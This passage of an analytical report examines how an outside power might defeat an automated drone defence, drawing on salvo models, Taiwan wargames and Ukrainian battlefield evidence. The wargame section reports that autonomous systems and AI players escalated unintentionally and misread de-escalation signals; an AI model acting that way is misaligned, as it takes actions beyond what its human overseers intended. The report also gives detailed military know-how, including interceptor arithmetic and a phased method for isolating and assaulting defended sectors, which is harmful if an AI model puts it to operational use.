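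In this model the best targets are therefore production and supply. If the intervener cuts deliveries from 450 drones a day to 90, the effectiveness it needs falls from 36 times a drone's to 11, even if it destroys none of the drones already deployed. Since ρ counts the drones that arrive at the front, wrecking the railways that carry them could work as well as wrecking the factories. The effect might be slow, because a ruler who had filled his depots before the war could keep deliveries going for months after the factories stopped. Still, strikes could also prepare for an occupation, and an intervener that intended one would probably have to begin with a long campaign against industry and transport.

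### Salvoes and the cost of stopping them

Lanchester modelled a steady stream of bullets and shells, each doing a little damage. Missiles and one-way drones arrive in groups, usually hit harder, and can be shot down on the way. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer and researcher, developed separate equations for such salvoes, and Davis argues that these describe drones better than Lanchester's do. In their basic step, the number of weapons that get through equals the number sent minus the number intercepted.

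Suppose 200 drones approach an airbase that has 120 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. If every interceptor targets a different drone, they stop 96 on average, and 104 get through. Stopping those 96 uses up all the interceptors, so any additional drones would also get through. A raid of 100 drones would achieve almost nothing, while a raid of 200 could put the base out of action.

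The result also depends on coordination. If the 120 interceptors chose their targets at random, some would chase the same drone, and about 124 drones would get through instead of 104. Software is good at assigning targets quickly, so an automated defence should be close to the lower figure. If the defence also had time to see which drones had survived and fire again, it would need about 250 interceptors on average to stop all 200.

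Hughes set out to show that navies should concentrate their strength in fewer, more capable ships but, according to Davis, found the opposite. When striking power exceeds defensive power, a weaker but dispersed fleet can destroy a stronger one if it fires the first salvo. Davis argues that an army approaching through territory full of enemy drones should follow Hughes and stay dispersed, and that Lanchester's advice to concentrate applies only once the army has suppressed the drones and is ready to assault. An intervener would have to disperse first and then concentrate, and its troops would be most exposed during the change.

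The price of each interception matters in a long war. Pettyjohn and Campbell give a price of $15,000 for the Surveyor, an interceptor drone that has shot down thousands of Russian Gerans, Russia's version of the Shahed. At an 80 per cent success rate, stopping each drone would cost an average of $18,750, and the 120 interceptors in the example would cost $1.8 million. At the same rate, an American laser-guided rocket, the APKWS, which costs $15,000 to $20,000, would cost up to $25,000 per drone stopped. A ground-launched Hellfire missile, which costs $50,000 to $100,000, would cost $62,500 to $125,000 per drone stopped.

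Whether those prices are worth paying depends on the cost of the incoming drone and the value of its target. Ukraine's 2026 budget of 30 billion euros for nine million drones implies an average of about 3,300 euros each, so using interceptors against average drones would be far too expensive. But most of those drones probably lack the range to threaten a distant airbase, and the long-range ones cost more. Spending $18,750 to stop a $5,000 drone is also sensible if the drone was about to destroy an $80 million F-35 on the ground. The Surveyor's low price relative to an F-35 does not help a ruler much against one in flight, because the Surveyor's top speed of 175 miles an hour is too slow to catch it.

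The exchange looks worse for the intervener on the ground. Davis calculates that one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, costs as much as 130 FPV drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the price of one missile buys 13 successful attacks. He also estimates that one operator, flying one drone at a time, could attack an approaching tank six times before the tank's gun came within range. An automated defence would not be limited to one drone per operator.

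Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid on a Chinese invasion fleet by 100 one-way attack drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three, but they would force the fleet to use up interceptors and leave it poorly prepared to stop the missiles. China's navy has more than 140 major surface warships. At a constant rate, 140 hits would take 14 such raids, with 1,400 drones and 700 Harpoons. Later raids might damage more ships as the fleet ran out of interceptors, or fewer if it had found the launchers. An intervener with a navy smaller than China's could not withstand many such raids.

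### Wargames about Taiwan

Most of the published wargames on attacking a well-armed defence concern Taiwan. The best-known is *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its players fought 24 games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026, using a base scenario and several others.

In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion. In the base scenario, the United States and Japan lost nearly 450 combat aircraft and 40 ships, while China lost 155 combat aircraft and nearly 140 ships (The Washington Times, 2023). Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* reports that China lost 90 per cent of its amphibious fleet, and that American losses included two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other warships and more than 3,000 dead in three weeks.

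CSIS ran its wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2022, and it is now dated because crewed submarines, bombers and fighter-bombers did most of the damage to the invasion fleet. Its results are still a warning to an intervener. China had to land an army from the sea, as an intervener might, and lost nearly all the ships it needed for that. The United States won, but it lost two carriers while operating within reach of a large missile force. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, CSIS also found that the defence worked only if Taiwan's troops had the will to fight, because otherwise they would not slow the invaders long enough for the Americans to destroy the Chinese fleet. An automated defence would meet that condition for as long as the ruler himself did not give up.

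Drones played a larger part in other wargames from those years. TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reported that swarms of fairly cheap, networked and highly autonomous drones had been decisive for the defenders in simulations by the US Air Force and outside organisations, including RAND. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), however, concluded that drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan. It drew on case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and on a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through their moves, held to develop ideas for using drones in such a war. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because an important job for the drones in RAND's work on Taiwan was to find ships for long-range missiles to hit.

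The most useful CNAS finding for an intervener is that American drones would have to fly a long way to reach the fighting, so they would need more range and endurance and would cost more than the drones used in Ukraine. China, which is next door, was better placed to use drones than the United States or Taiwan. Any intervener that comes from far away has the same problem. The defender can fill its border with drones that fly five kilometres, while the intervener has to buy drones that fly hundreds or carry short-range ones there in ships and aircraft that the defender can attack.

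Two years later, Pettyjohn and Campbell of CNAS set out a concept for a drone-heavy defence of Taiwan. It is an operating concept rather than a wargame, and it still has human crews, but it is probably the closest published design to an automated defence against a landing. Long-range drones, drone boats and underwater drones would attack the fleet from 80 kilometres out. They would strike any ship they met, so they would not need to identify valuable targets through heavy jamming. From 40 kilometres to 5, freshly laid sea mines would slow the landing craft while salvoes of 15 to 20 drones attacked them from several directions. Because the beaches are small, the craft would cover the last 5 kilometres in waves of about 20, spending roughly ten minutes under fire from short-range drones and rockets. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend that Taiwan test the idea, and they accept that Chinese ballistic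 missiles would quickly overwhelm the island's missile defences. The defenders would hide during the bombardment and save their weapons for the ships. This agrees with the theory, since it concedes strikes in order to prevent an occupation.

An intervener could also impose a blockade, which might reduce the supply of new drones without an assault. CSIS tested one in *Lights Out?*, a later series of 26 games in which China tried to cut Taiwan off by sea. China could do serious harm, especially to Taiwan's energy supply, but the blockade created pressures to escalate that were hard to contain. A country with friendly land borders would be harder to cut off than an island.

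### Games with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame in which the forces were partly autonomous. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used the settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put its bombers on alert. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND's researchers also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

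This finding matters most for strikes, because an intervener that wants to destroy only one factory relies on the defender to recognise that the attack is limited. An officer might wait for instructions when a few bombers cross the border, but software programmed to respond to any intrusion could launch everything within range before the ruler heard about it. Salvo arithmetic gives him a reason to allow this, because the side that waits may lose its missiles on the ground. However, the finding comes from one exploratory game six years ago, and a cautious ruler could require his own approval for any attack outside his borders.

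In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments on a much smaller scale. They used companies of combat vehicles, some remotely operated and some fully autonomous, on the board of a commercial wargame. They had to modify the game's rules and its engagement statistics, the tables used to determine who hits whom. Every designer who adds a new weapon to a game faces this problem, and it limits how much anyone can learn from the result.

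### Assumed kill rates and human players

The salvo example shows how sensitive such results are to the interceptors' assumed success rate. At 80 per cent, 104 of the 200 drones get through. That number rises to 128 at 60 per cent and falls to 86 at 95 per cent, so an airbase that could survive 100 hits would be saved only at the highest rate. Test data can be a poor guide to the real rate, because it is affected by jamming, weather and an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks. There are no operational data for an automated defence, so a designer would have to use rates from forces with human crews.

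Running a game 24 times does not remove this uncertainty, because every run can share the same mistaken assumption. CSIS partly addressed this by playing several scenarios. Its conclusion that China would usually fail held in most of them, which makes it more reliable than the exact loss figures. The games also cover short wars. In three weeks of fighting, each side's initial stocks decide almost everything, but in a year-long war the rate at which each side replaces its losses could matter more than the opening battles.

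None of these games or models deals with removal, since they measure ships sunk, aircraft lost and territory held.

Human players may also be poor substitutes for an automated defence, because they get tired, worry about casualties and guess what other people will do, and an automated defence might do none of these things. A designer could let an AI play the defender instead. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries through a border crisis, and argues that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Until someone finds out, a designer can't tell whether an AI player is behaving as the software in a real defence would or responding to the way the game was written.

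## Ground attacks against drone defences in Ukraine

Ground attacks in Ukraine are the closest existing parallel to an assault on an automated defence. Two armies have been attacking each other's drone-covered lines for about three years, and researchers have recorded their advances and losses. Wargame designers, by contrast, have to assume how often drones hit their targets. The evidence from Ukraine applies mainly to interventions that aim to occupy territory, because both armies are fighting for land.

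### How the kill zone works

The kill zone is the belt on both sides of the front in which drones are likely to hit anything that visibly moves. Taras Myshak, the spokesman for a Ukrainian assault brigade, described it in NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) as full of Russian drones, mines and artillery, and under constant surveillance.

*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how Ukrainian units detect and strike targets. Watling wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, after visiting Ukrainian units. Reconnaissance drones watch the ground, receivers pick up radio signals, and acoustic sensors warn of approaching drones. Command posts combine these feeds, and officers choose a weapon to suit the target. Eight to ten artillery shells will usually destroy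 an unprotected target. FPV drones can follow a moving vehicle or a single soldier, while heavier bomber drones, which mostly fly at night, drop larger munitions and lay mines. If a large force is assembling, Ukrainian units often mine its expected route before it sets off.

Armies have traditionally broken through by surprising the enemy with concentrated armour, infantry and artillery, as Ukraine trained to do for its failed 2023 offensive. Watling argues that this no longer works because the defender sees the force gathering and has time to respond. Crews in neighbouring sectors can fire into the threatened one, so the attackers face many more weapons than those directly in front of them. The defenders can also identify and destroy the most important vehicles, such as mine-clearers, before they reach the front. Attackers who do get through soon need fuel and ammunition, and the vehicles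 bringing these are easier to hit than the assault force. The attack therefore runs out of supplies before it can turn a breach into a breakthrough.

Tanks have become rare near the front. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of it between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern front alone in May 2023. Russian infantry have mostly turned to infiltration. Groups of two to five soldiers walk forward under thermal sheeting, which they hold away from their bodies to hide their heat. Each soldier has a radio round his neck and a torch between his legs so he can see his feet, and a command post tracks the group by drone and directs it.

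The kill zone has widened quickly, although writers measure it differently. *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) recalls that the contested ground between the armies was 1 or 2 kilometres wide at most when Maurin's volunteer platoon went into action near Pokrovsk in January 2025. According to Watling, by August 2025 the contested zone was usually about 15 kilometres across, and Ukraine could systematically attack Russian forces in a belt of about 30 kilometres. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (Institute for the Study of War, May 2026) put the dangerous area at 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, and added that neither army could mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (CSIS, mid-2026) gives a width of roughly 20 to 40 kilometres. In October, Myre reported for NPR that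 the zone was 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) wide on both sides of the line.

The danger is much greater near the front line. According to Watling, most FPV kills in 2025 happened within 3 kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions, partly because attacks on drone pilots had forced them to work from farther back. Farther from the front, the main difficulty is supply. CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (January 2026) found that vehicles struggled to move within 15 kilometres of the front, so soldiers had to walk the last 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions.

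Reports in 2025 and 2026 commonly attributed about 80 per cent of casualties to drones, and CSIS mentions estimates of over 90 per cent for Russian casualties. Neither figure shows that drones alone could have stopped the attacks. A drone may kill a soldier who is in the open only because a minefield blocked his route or a shell wrecked his vehicle. The share of casualties caused by drones also depends on what other weapons an army has. Watling reports that Ukraine relied on drones partly because it was short of other weapons and infantry, and senior drone officers told him that this made them use FPV drones very inefficiently.

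### How slowly attackers advance

CSIS measures an offensive by the straight-line distance that the front line moved, averaged over the days the offensive lasted. Its two reports give these results:

| Offensive towards | Attacker | Period | Distance (km) | Metres per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasiv Yar | Russia | Feb 2024 – Jan 2026 | 10 | 15 |
| Kupiansk | Russia | Nov 2024 – Jan 2026 | 9.5 | 23 |
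| Pokrovsk | Russia | Feb 2024 – Jan 2026 | just under 50 | 70 |
| Huliaipole | Russia | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 18.5 | 297 |
| Kostiantynivka | Russia | Aug 2025 – June 2026 | 16 | 50 |
| Sloviansk | Russia | Dec 2025 – June 2026 | 15 | 90 |
| Oleksandrivka area | Ukraine | Jan – June 2026 | 12 | 90 |

Early in the war, in 2022, armies moved between 3,000 and more than 7,000 metres a day. CSIS compares the recent pace to the Battle of the Somme in 1916. Its method doesn't show pauses and treats the front as a clear line, although small Russian and Ukrainian positions are now mixed together across the kill zone. Even so, the differences between the offensives are too large to be an effect of the method. Russian troops advanced about twenty times as fast towards Huliaipole as towards Chasiv Yar, where the defenders had high ground and a canal. Drones covered both places, so drone density can't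 be the only thing that determines how fast an army advances.

Russia's average gains fell from 9.76 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 to 2.9 in the same months of 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The 2026 figure up to 21 May was about 4.6 when it included areas that Russian soldiers had infiltrated but did not control. In April and May, Russia had a net loss of roughly 400 square kilometres by CSIS's count.

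Russian casualties per square kilometre gained also rose. CSIS estimates that Russia had about 415,000 soldiers killed, wounded or missing in 2025, when it seized 4,831 square kilometres of Ukraine, or about 86 casualties per square kilometre. For early 2026, CSIS estimates 30,000 to 34,000 casualties a month. With gains of 2.9 square kilometres a day, that is about 345 to 390 per square kilometre, or about 220 to 245 if the infiltrated areas count as gains. These figures are rough because they combine two organisations' estimates and include soldiers lost while defending. Even at the 2025 rate, an intervener would suffer about 86,000 casualties in taking 1,000 square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than Hong Kong, and few governments would accept such losses.

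### A method for taking one sector

Some Ukrainian units have attacked far more efficiently. Watling pieced together their method from conversations with several officers, who described it in different words. The method has seven phases and usually takes five to ten days.

In the first phase the attackers survey the sector. They shoot down the defender's reconnaissance drones and overload his air defences so that their own drones can search up to about 30 kilometres behind the sector for supply routes, guns, jammers and drone crews. In the second phase they isolate the sector by destroying those supporting units, cratering the roads and dropping mines on them. Some fresh troops and supplies can still get through, as long as the defender loses as much in bringing them in as he delivers. In the third phase the attackers wear down the troops inside the sector, aiming for command posts, ammunition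 and fighting positions. Each phase takes a day or two.

The next three phases follow quickly. FPV drones circle over the defenders, often without a particular target, to stop them from moving. The attackers' map of the defenders' positions is only useful while the defenders stay put. Artillery, jammers and ground robots with mounted weapons then suppress the defenders. Finally, armoured vehicles bring up infantry, who clear the positions with grenades. In the seventh phase, fresh troops replace the assault force and dig new positions, since the enemy knows where the old ones are.

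Jamming also disrupts the attackers' own drones, so ordinary artillery becomes more valuable during the assault. Attackers prefer bad weather and the times of day when soldiers stand out least from the ground on thermal cameras. Tanks are still useful in small numbers. A tank with added protection can survive 10 to 15 FPV drone hits with repairable damage. Watling met a platoon that had kept four captured Russian tanks running for over a year, though drones hit them two to 12 times in each operation.

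According to Ukrainian officers, successful attacks using this method lose about 5 per cent of the force in good terrain and 10 per cent in bad. Unsuccessful assaults without it can lose up to 50 per cent. Watling warns that the numbers come from only two commanders, both of whom helped develop the method. The comparison is also unfair, because it sets successes with the method against failures without it, and a failed attack would probably bring heavy losses either way. A better argument for the method is that a commander can call off the attack at any phase, before sending any infantry forward.

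Watling estimates that an attack of this kind by a single company, usually one or two hundred soldiers, will probably need a battalion's worth of supporting units. He also notes that many Ukrainian units lack the training or equipment to attempt one.

### Attacks on drone crews and supply lines

Russia was the first to build a long campaign around isolating the defenders. From early 2025, an elite Russian drone unit called Rubikon attacked Ukrainian supply routes well behind the front, which helped Russian forces take Pokrovsk after a 22-month campaign. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the approach began to fail in late 2025, after Ukraine set out to kill Rubikon's operators. Rubikon was also expanding, which probably lowered the quality of its recruits and training.

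Ukraine then ran a similar campaign. It attacked Russian radars and anti-aircraft missiles so that more of its drones could fly deeper, and the institute counted at least 107 such strikes between November 2025 and May 2026. Drones such as the Hornet, which costs about $6,000 and can fly 150 kilometres, attacked lorries on highways more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Other drones hit freight trains. Nearer the front, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian drone crews, targeting 117 launch positions in one 24-hour period in May. An official in the Ukrainian president's office said in April that Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. That is a small lead overall, but Ukraine could concentrate its drones. A Russian military blogger said Ukraine flew 300 to 400 at once over a small area during a counterattack in February.

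Armoured vehicles could then return to the attack. In March 2026 some got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions near Oleksandrivka, and in May others got two to five kilometres behind such positions near Borova. Ukraine did not hold all the ground the vehicles reached near Oleksandrivka, where CSIS found that the front had moved only about 12 kilometres by June. The institute writes that bringing such vehicles this close to the Russian kill zone had been "categorically impossible in 2025". This seems too strong, given the tank platoon that Watling met in August of that year.

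Ukraine also had some luck on 1 February, when SpaceX cut Russian forces off from Starlink, its satellite internet service, and Russian drone crews had to use antennas that were easier to spot. The institute thinks this helped but was not the main cause, because the counterattack had begun by 29 January. It accepts that neither army can yet manoeuvre on a larger scale, and it expects Russia to find countermeasures. The institute also argues for more Western aid to Ukraine because it considers the opportunity temporary, and this may make its reading somewhat hopeful.

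### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi was a Ukrainian counteroffensive north of Lyman, in Donetsk region, that the 3rd Army Corps kept secret until September 2026. Its commanders say preparations began in May, according to Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site. For months Ukrainian forces cut off supplies to the Russian drone operators, electronic warfare crews and other support units defending the area. Meduza regards such units as the backbone of any defence in this war. In the autumn, small assault groups quickly took a substantial area, advancing 10 to 15 kilometres.

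Operation Vivaldi combined infantry, air defence, electronic warfare, drones and ground robots. In *Inside Operation Vivaldi*, Delyurman (2026) describes watching four men in a dugout join an attack on a single Russian howitzer. Other units had already been firing rockets and drones at its position for hours. The crew's drone scored a direct hit, but someone then reported that the howitzer had survived. Ukraine had to carry out many attacks like this before its infantry could move.

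The infantry still struggled. *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (Terajima, 2026) describes the attack on the village of Shandryholove, which lay beyond a minefield and a river. The first group of three soldiers barely got across, and the next two groups set off mines and turned back. Those who crossed kept moving so that Russian drones and artillery couldn't pinpoint them, while others slipped behind the Russian troops and blocked their escape. Ukrainian forces needed more than a month to take the village, which covers 0.17 square kilometres. The battalion's commander blamed "abnormally" heavy mining.

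Zoria (2026) reports in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* that armoured vehicles elsewhere reached heavily fortified Russian positions without coming under drone attack. The Institute for the Study of War took this as a sign that Ukraine had gained the advantage in drones there. Robots took part in the assaults, but Axe (2026) stresses in *Armored assaults aren't dead* that soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground.

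Terajima puts the gains by 14 October at 277 square kilometres and 16 villages, while Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, gives about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres). Part of the gap may come from how each counts land that neither side firmly held before the operation.

Observers also disagree about what kind of success it was. Ha (2026), writing for the Institute for the Study of War in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 17, 2026*, considers that Vivaldi shows progress in restoring elements of tactical manoeuvre. Meduza saw "not even a hint of maneuver warfare" in the published videos and thought the pace and methods were the same as in other operations. The two are partly talking about different things, since vehicles can manoeuvre around a village without the front collapsing. Meduza seems to be right about the pace. If measured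 from the preparations in May, an advance of 10 to 15 kilometres by mid-October averages roughly 65 to 100 metres a day, about the speed of the other offensives of 2026.

### Whether skill or technology explains the stalemate

Stephen Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the war supported his theory that how forces are used matters more than which weapons they have, because results varied widely while the technology stayed much the same. Attackers gained ground quickly where the defence was shallow or badly prepared, as Ukraine did near Kharkiv in September 2022, and struggled against deep, well-prepared defences with reserves behind them.

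He wrote this before the mass production of FPV drones, but some later evidence supports him. The front had mostly stopped moving by late 2023, but Ukraine's drone force grew fastest in 2024, so drones can't have been the original cause of the stalemate. Maurin gives an example of how much cover still matters. Near Pokrovsk in January 2025, eight men from his platoon entered an open trench 80 metres long, and within 24 hours all of them were out of action. The next four lasted less than ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six riflemen in two camouflaged holes in a tree line held out for ten days against the same Russian assault. This is only one case, as Maurin acknowledges, and the enemy knew in advance where the trench was.

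The opposing view is that cheap drones have changed ground combat itself. Maurin leans this way despite his story, because he thinks being seen now kills soldiers faster than being outgunned. The Institute for the Study of War says drones have forced both armies to disperse, but adds that artillery, crewed weapons and prepared defences also make large-scale manoeuvre extremely difficult. On this view, skill helps soldiers survive in the kill zone but does not restore their ability to mass a large force and send it through a gap.

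Biddle seems to be right that skilled troops can take a defended position with tolerable losses, as Watling's officers and the soldiers in Vivaldi did. But neither army has turned such a success into a rapid breakthrough since late 2023, even when it had months to prepare and controlled the air locally with its drones. A NATO army might do better because it would have better-trained troops and a stronger air force than either side, and Russia has never won control of the air over Ukraine. But nobody has tested such an army against a kill zone 30 kilometres wide.

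### What would change without drone crews

The recent successful attacks all depended on killing, cutting off or frightening the people who fly drones, and an automated defence would have no such people. Watling argues that crews are good targets because FPV pilots have to stay still while flying, a reconnaissance team may have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, and both give off radio signals that the enemy can trace. The defender also loses a pilot's experience when he is killed, but would lose only hardware if an automated launcher were destroyed.

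Isolation would probably take longer too. A drone in a crate does not need food, water or a replacement after two weeks.

The intervener also couldn't use fear against the defence. *Vivaldi's secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots* (Zoria, 2026) describes how reconnaissance units mapped Russian command posts so that strikes on them would cause panic. Machines wouldn't panic, although losing a command post could still leave them without orders or new information. Fear can also keep soldiers in place. The Ukrainians attacking the howitzer told Delyurman that its crew stayed because they were more afraid of their own commanders.

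Automation could also make the kill zone deadlier. Watling noticed that Ukrainian drone operators could see far more targets than they could hit. Software that could fly FPV drones reliably would remove that limit, but in August 2025 it was not good enough. One experienced commander said his pilots would not let a drone home in on a target by itself while they still had a video link, except against a few types of target. By mid-2026 the Hornet was using AI to find targets, recognise decoys by their shape, surface and heat, and guide itself at the end of its flight.

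Some of the other causes of the stalemate would help an automated defence as much as a human one. Mines, which held up the attack on Shandryholove, are already automatic. Infantry are harder to replace. Watling insists that they are the ones who hold ground, and Russian infiltrators have succeeded largely because Ukraine doesn't have enough of them to watch every tree line. An automated defence could close those gaps with enough sensors and ground robots. Without them, the intervener's soldiers could hide in cellars inside the defended zone, much as Russian soldiers do now.

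CSIS attributes Russia's losses partly to poor training, corruption, low morale and a failure to coordinate different arms. An intervener without these faults should lose fewer people, but it might not advance much faster, since Ukraine's better-planned attack near Oleksandrivka averaged the same 90 metres a day as Russia's towards Sloviansk. Russia and Ukraine both have vast numbers of drones, and the attacks that worked came where the attacker had more of them than the defender. An intervener would therefore need to bring enough drones to outnumber the defender's in at least one sector before it could copy Ukraine's methods.

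Time may be the biggest obstacle. If an intervener repeated Vivaldi every five months and gained 10 to 15 kilometres each time, it would need roughly three to four years to reach a capital 100 kilometres from the border. It also could not count on a sudden collapse like the one near Kharkiv in 2022, when Russian troops fled.

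## What unmanned forces still depend on

Besides the drone crews that attackers hunt in Ukraine, unmanned weapons need other people to load, launch, repair and retrieve them. The share of this work that machines can already do is probably the best measure of how far today's forces are from an automated defence. A defence without people would still depend on communications, computers and electricity, which an intervener could attack instead of the crews.

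### What ground robots do in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots now complete more than 30,000 missions a month. *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (UNITED24 Media) gives the defence ministry's totals for January to August 2026, and *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) adds the October figure. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) counts the Russian ground robots that Ukrainian drones hit each month.

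| 2026 | Ukrainian ground robot missions | Russian ground robots hit |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,664 | 370 |
| July | 19,940 | 456 |
| August | 25,143 | 511 |
| October | 31,398 | – |

The October total averages just over 1,000 missions a day, or slightly less than one per kilometre of the 1,200-kilometre front. Farrell attributes the growth to the kill zone, which ordinary supply vehicles can no longer cross.

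Supply and evacuation must account for nearly all ground robot missions, though the ministry does not seem to have published an exact share. Farrell calls the vast majority of missions simple supply runs. Ukrinform's *Ground robots complete over 30,000 logistics and evacuation missions in a month* (2026) describes all of October's missions as supply or evacuation, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* does the same for January to August. Combat missions are rare by comparison. The commander of NC13, a unit that uses robots only for combat, told Tucha (2026) in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* that it had carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months. Even 20 units as active as NC13 would have added only about 3,300 missions, or 3 per cent of the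 total for January to August.

The totals probably make the robots look somewhat more reliable than they are, because Ukraine's Delta battlefield software logs only successful missions. Units also have a reason to record each trip, since every logged mission earns them points they can spend on equipment. The totals don't separate robots that drove themselves from those steered by a person. Nearly all must have been steered, since Ukrainian units and companies were still announcing single AI-driven missions as firsts in the autumn.

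An automated defence would need fewer of these trips, because much of the cargo is food and water for soldiers, and there would be no wounded to evacuate. Evacuation seems to be the smaller part of the work. According to Ukrinform's *National Guard delivers 6,200 tonnes of cargo with drones and ground robots* (2026), the drones and ground robots of Ukraine's National Guard had moved almost 6,200 tonnes of supplies but evacuated only 499 soldiers, some of them dead.

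Ukraine has published conflicting counts of the Russian robots it has destroyed. Its drone units reported 4,073 destroyed or disabled between January and late November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Drone units have hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots this year* (2026). But Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the General Staff's total for the whole war was only 3,213 on 23 November. The drone units' figure is therefore at least 860 too high by the General Staff's count, and more if Russia lost any robots before 2026. The drone units may be including robots that Russian mechanics later repaired, or counting some robots twice. Ukraine says these losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again, an option that an automated defence would not have.

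### Robots in combat

Armed ground robots have had some success holding positions and destroying targets. In 2025, soldiers who later formed NC13 held a position for 45 days with a single robot carrying a machine gun. The unit now sends two robots loaded with explosives against a dugout that would otherwise take up to eight soldiers to clear. It claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but it counts everyone it would have had to send, as if all of them would have died.

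Robots also took over some dangerous jobs during Operation Vivaldi. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* reports that heavy drones carried attack robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. The Third Army Corps said that robots replaced its sappers and cleared 30 kilometres of mined ground in two nights without losses (UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi*). That claim is difficult to reconcile with the mines that delayed the infantry at Shandryholove, in the same area, though the robots may have cleared different routes or arrived later.

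The largest robot assault reported so far failed. In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels said that 28 armed robots from the Third Army Corps had attacked Russian positions near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight carrying explosives to detonate on arrival. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, the Russians said that their reconnaissance had spotted the group and that FPV and bomb-dropping drones had beaten it back. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won but thinks it won't matter much, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

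The details come only from the side that says it won. If they are accurate, drones can find and stop a group of robots much as they stop a column of crewed vehicles. An intervener could not avoid the dangers of the kill zone simply by sending robots ahead of its soldiers, although it would lose fewer people. The defender's ground robots would face the same problem if they counterattacked an intervener with enough drones.

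Robots also can't yet replace infantry indoors and underground. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from September 2026, found that they struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or trench as an infantry team can. Ukraine's Third Army Corps still wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of the year. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, says infantry now perform 10 per cent of the tasks they did before drones became a constant threat.

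### The people behind the machines

Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors of Ukraine's front at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres. She describes a front line held increasingly by machines and the "skeleton crews" that control them. But the number of fighters at the front is a poor measure of how automated an army is, because most of the work on the machines takes place farther back.

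Steering is the task closest to automation. In late August 2026, Ukraine's Achilles brigade sent ground robots on a 17-hour mission with an AI navigation module made by the Ukrainian company Tencore, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Off the road, the module looks for a path or for tracks left by other vehicles. It uses an obstacle's size and nature to judge whether the robot can pass, without needing to identify it as a fallen tree or a wrecked lorry. At night it uses a thermal camera. Tencore called this the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots, though Katola's *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (2026) notes that the company had earlier said only that it was "maybe" the first. Tencore is still working on robots that can keep moving without an operator, communications or GPS, and says most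 of the missions its customers have asked for require this.

A second trial gives a better idea of how much help the software needs. In October, a robot from the Lava regiment drove itself along 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre supply route near Kharkiv, and an operator took over for the other 1.4 kilometres (Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026)). Another system had already travelled the route and mapped the terrain in three dimensions with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. During the drive, the robot's cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the AI chose how to manoeuvre. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a drive of almost 20 kilometres, possibly the same one, in which the crew watched for mines and Russian drones while the robot drove itself.

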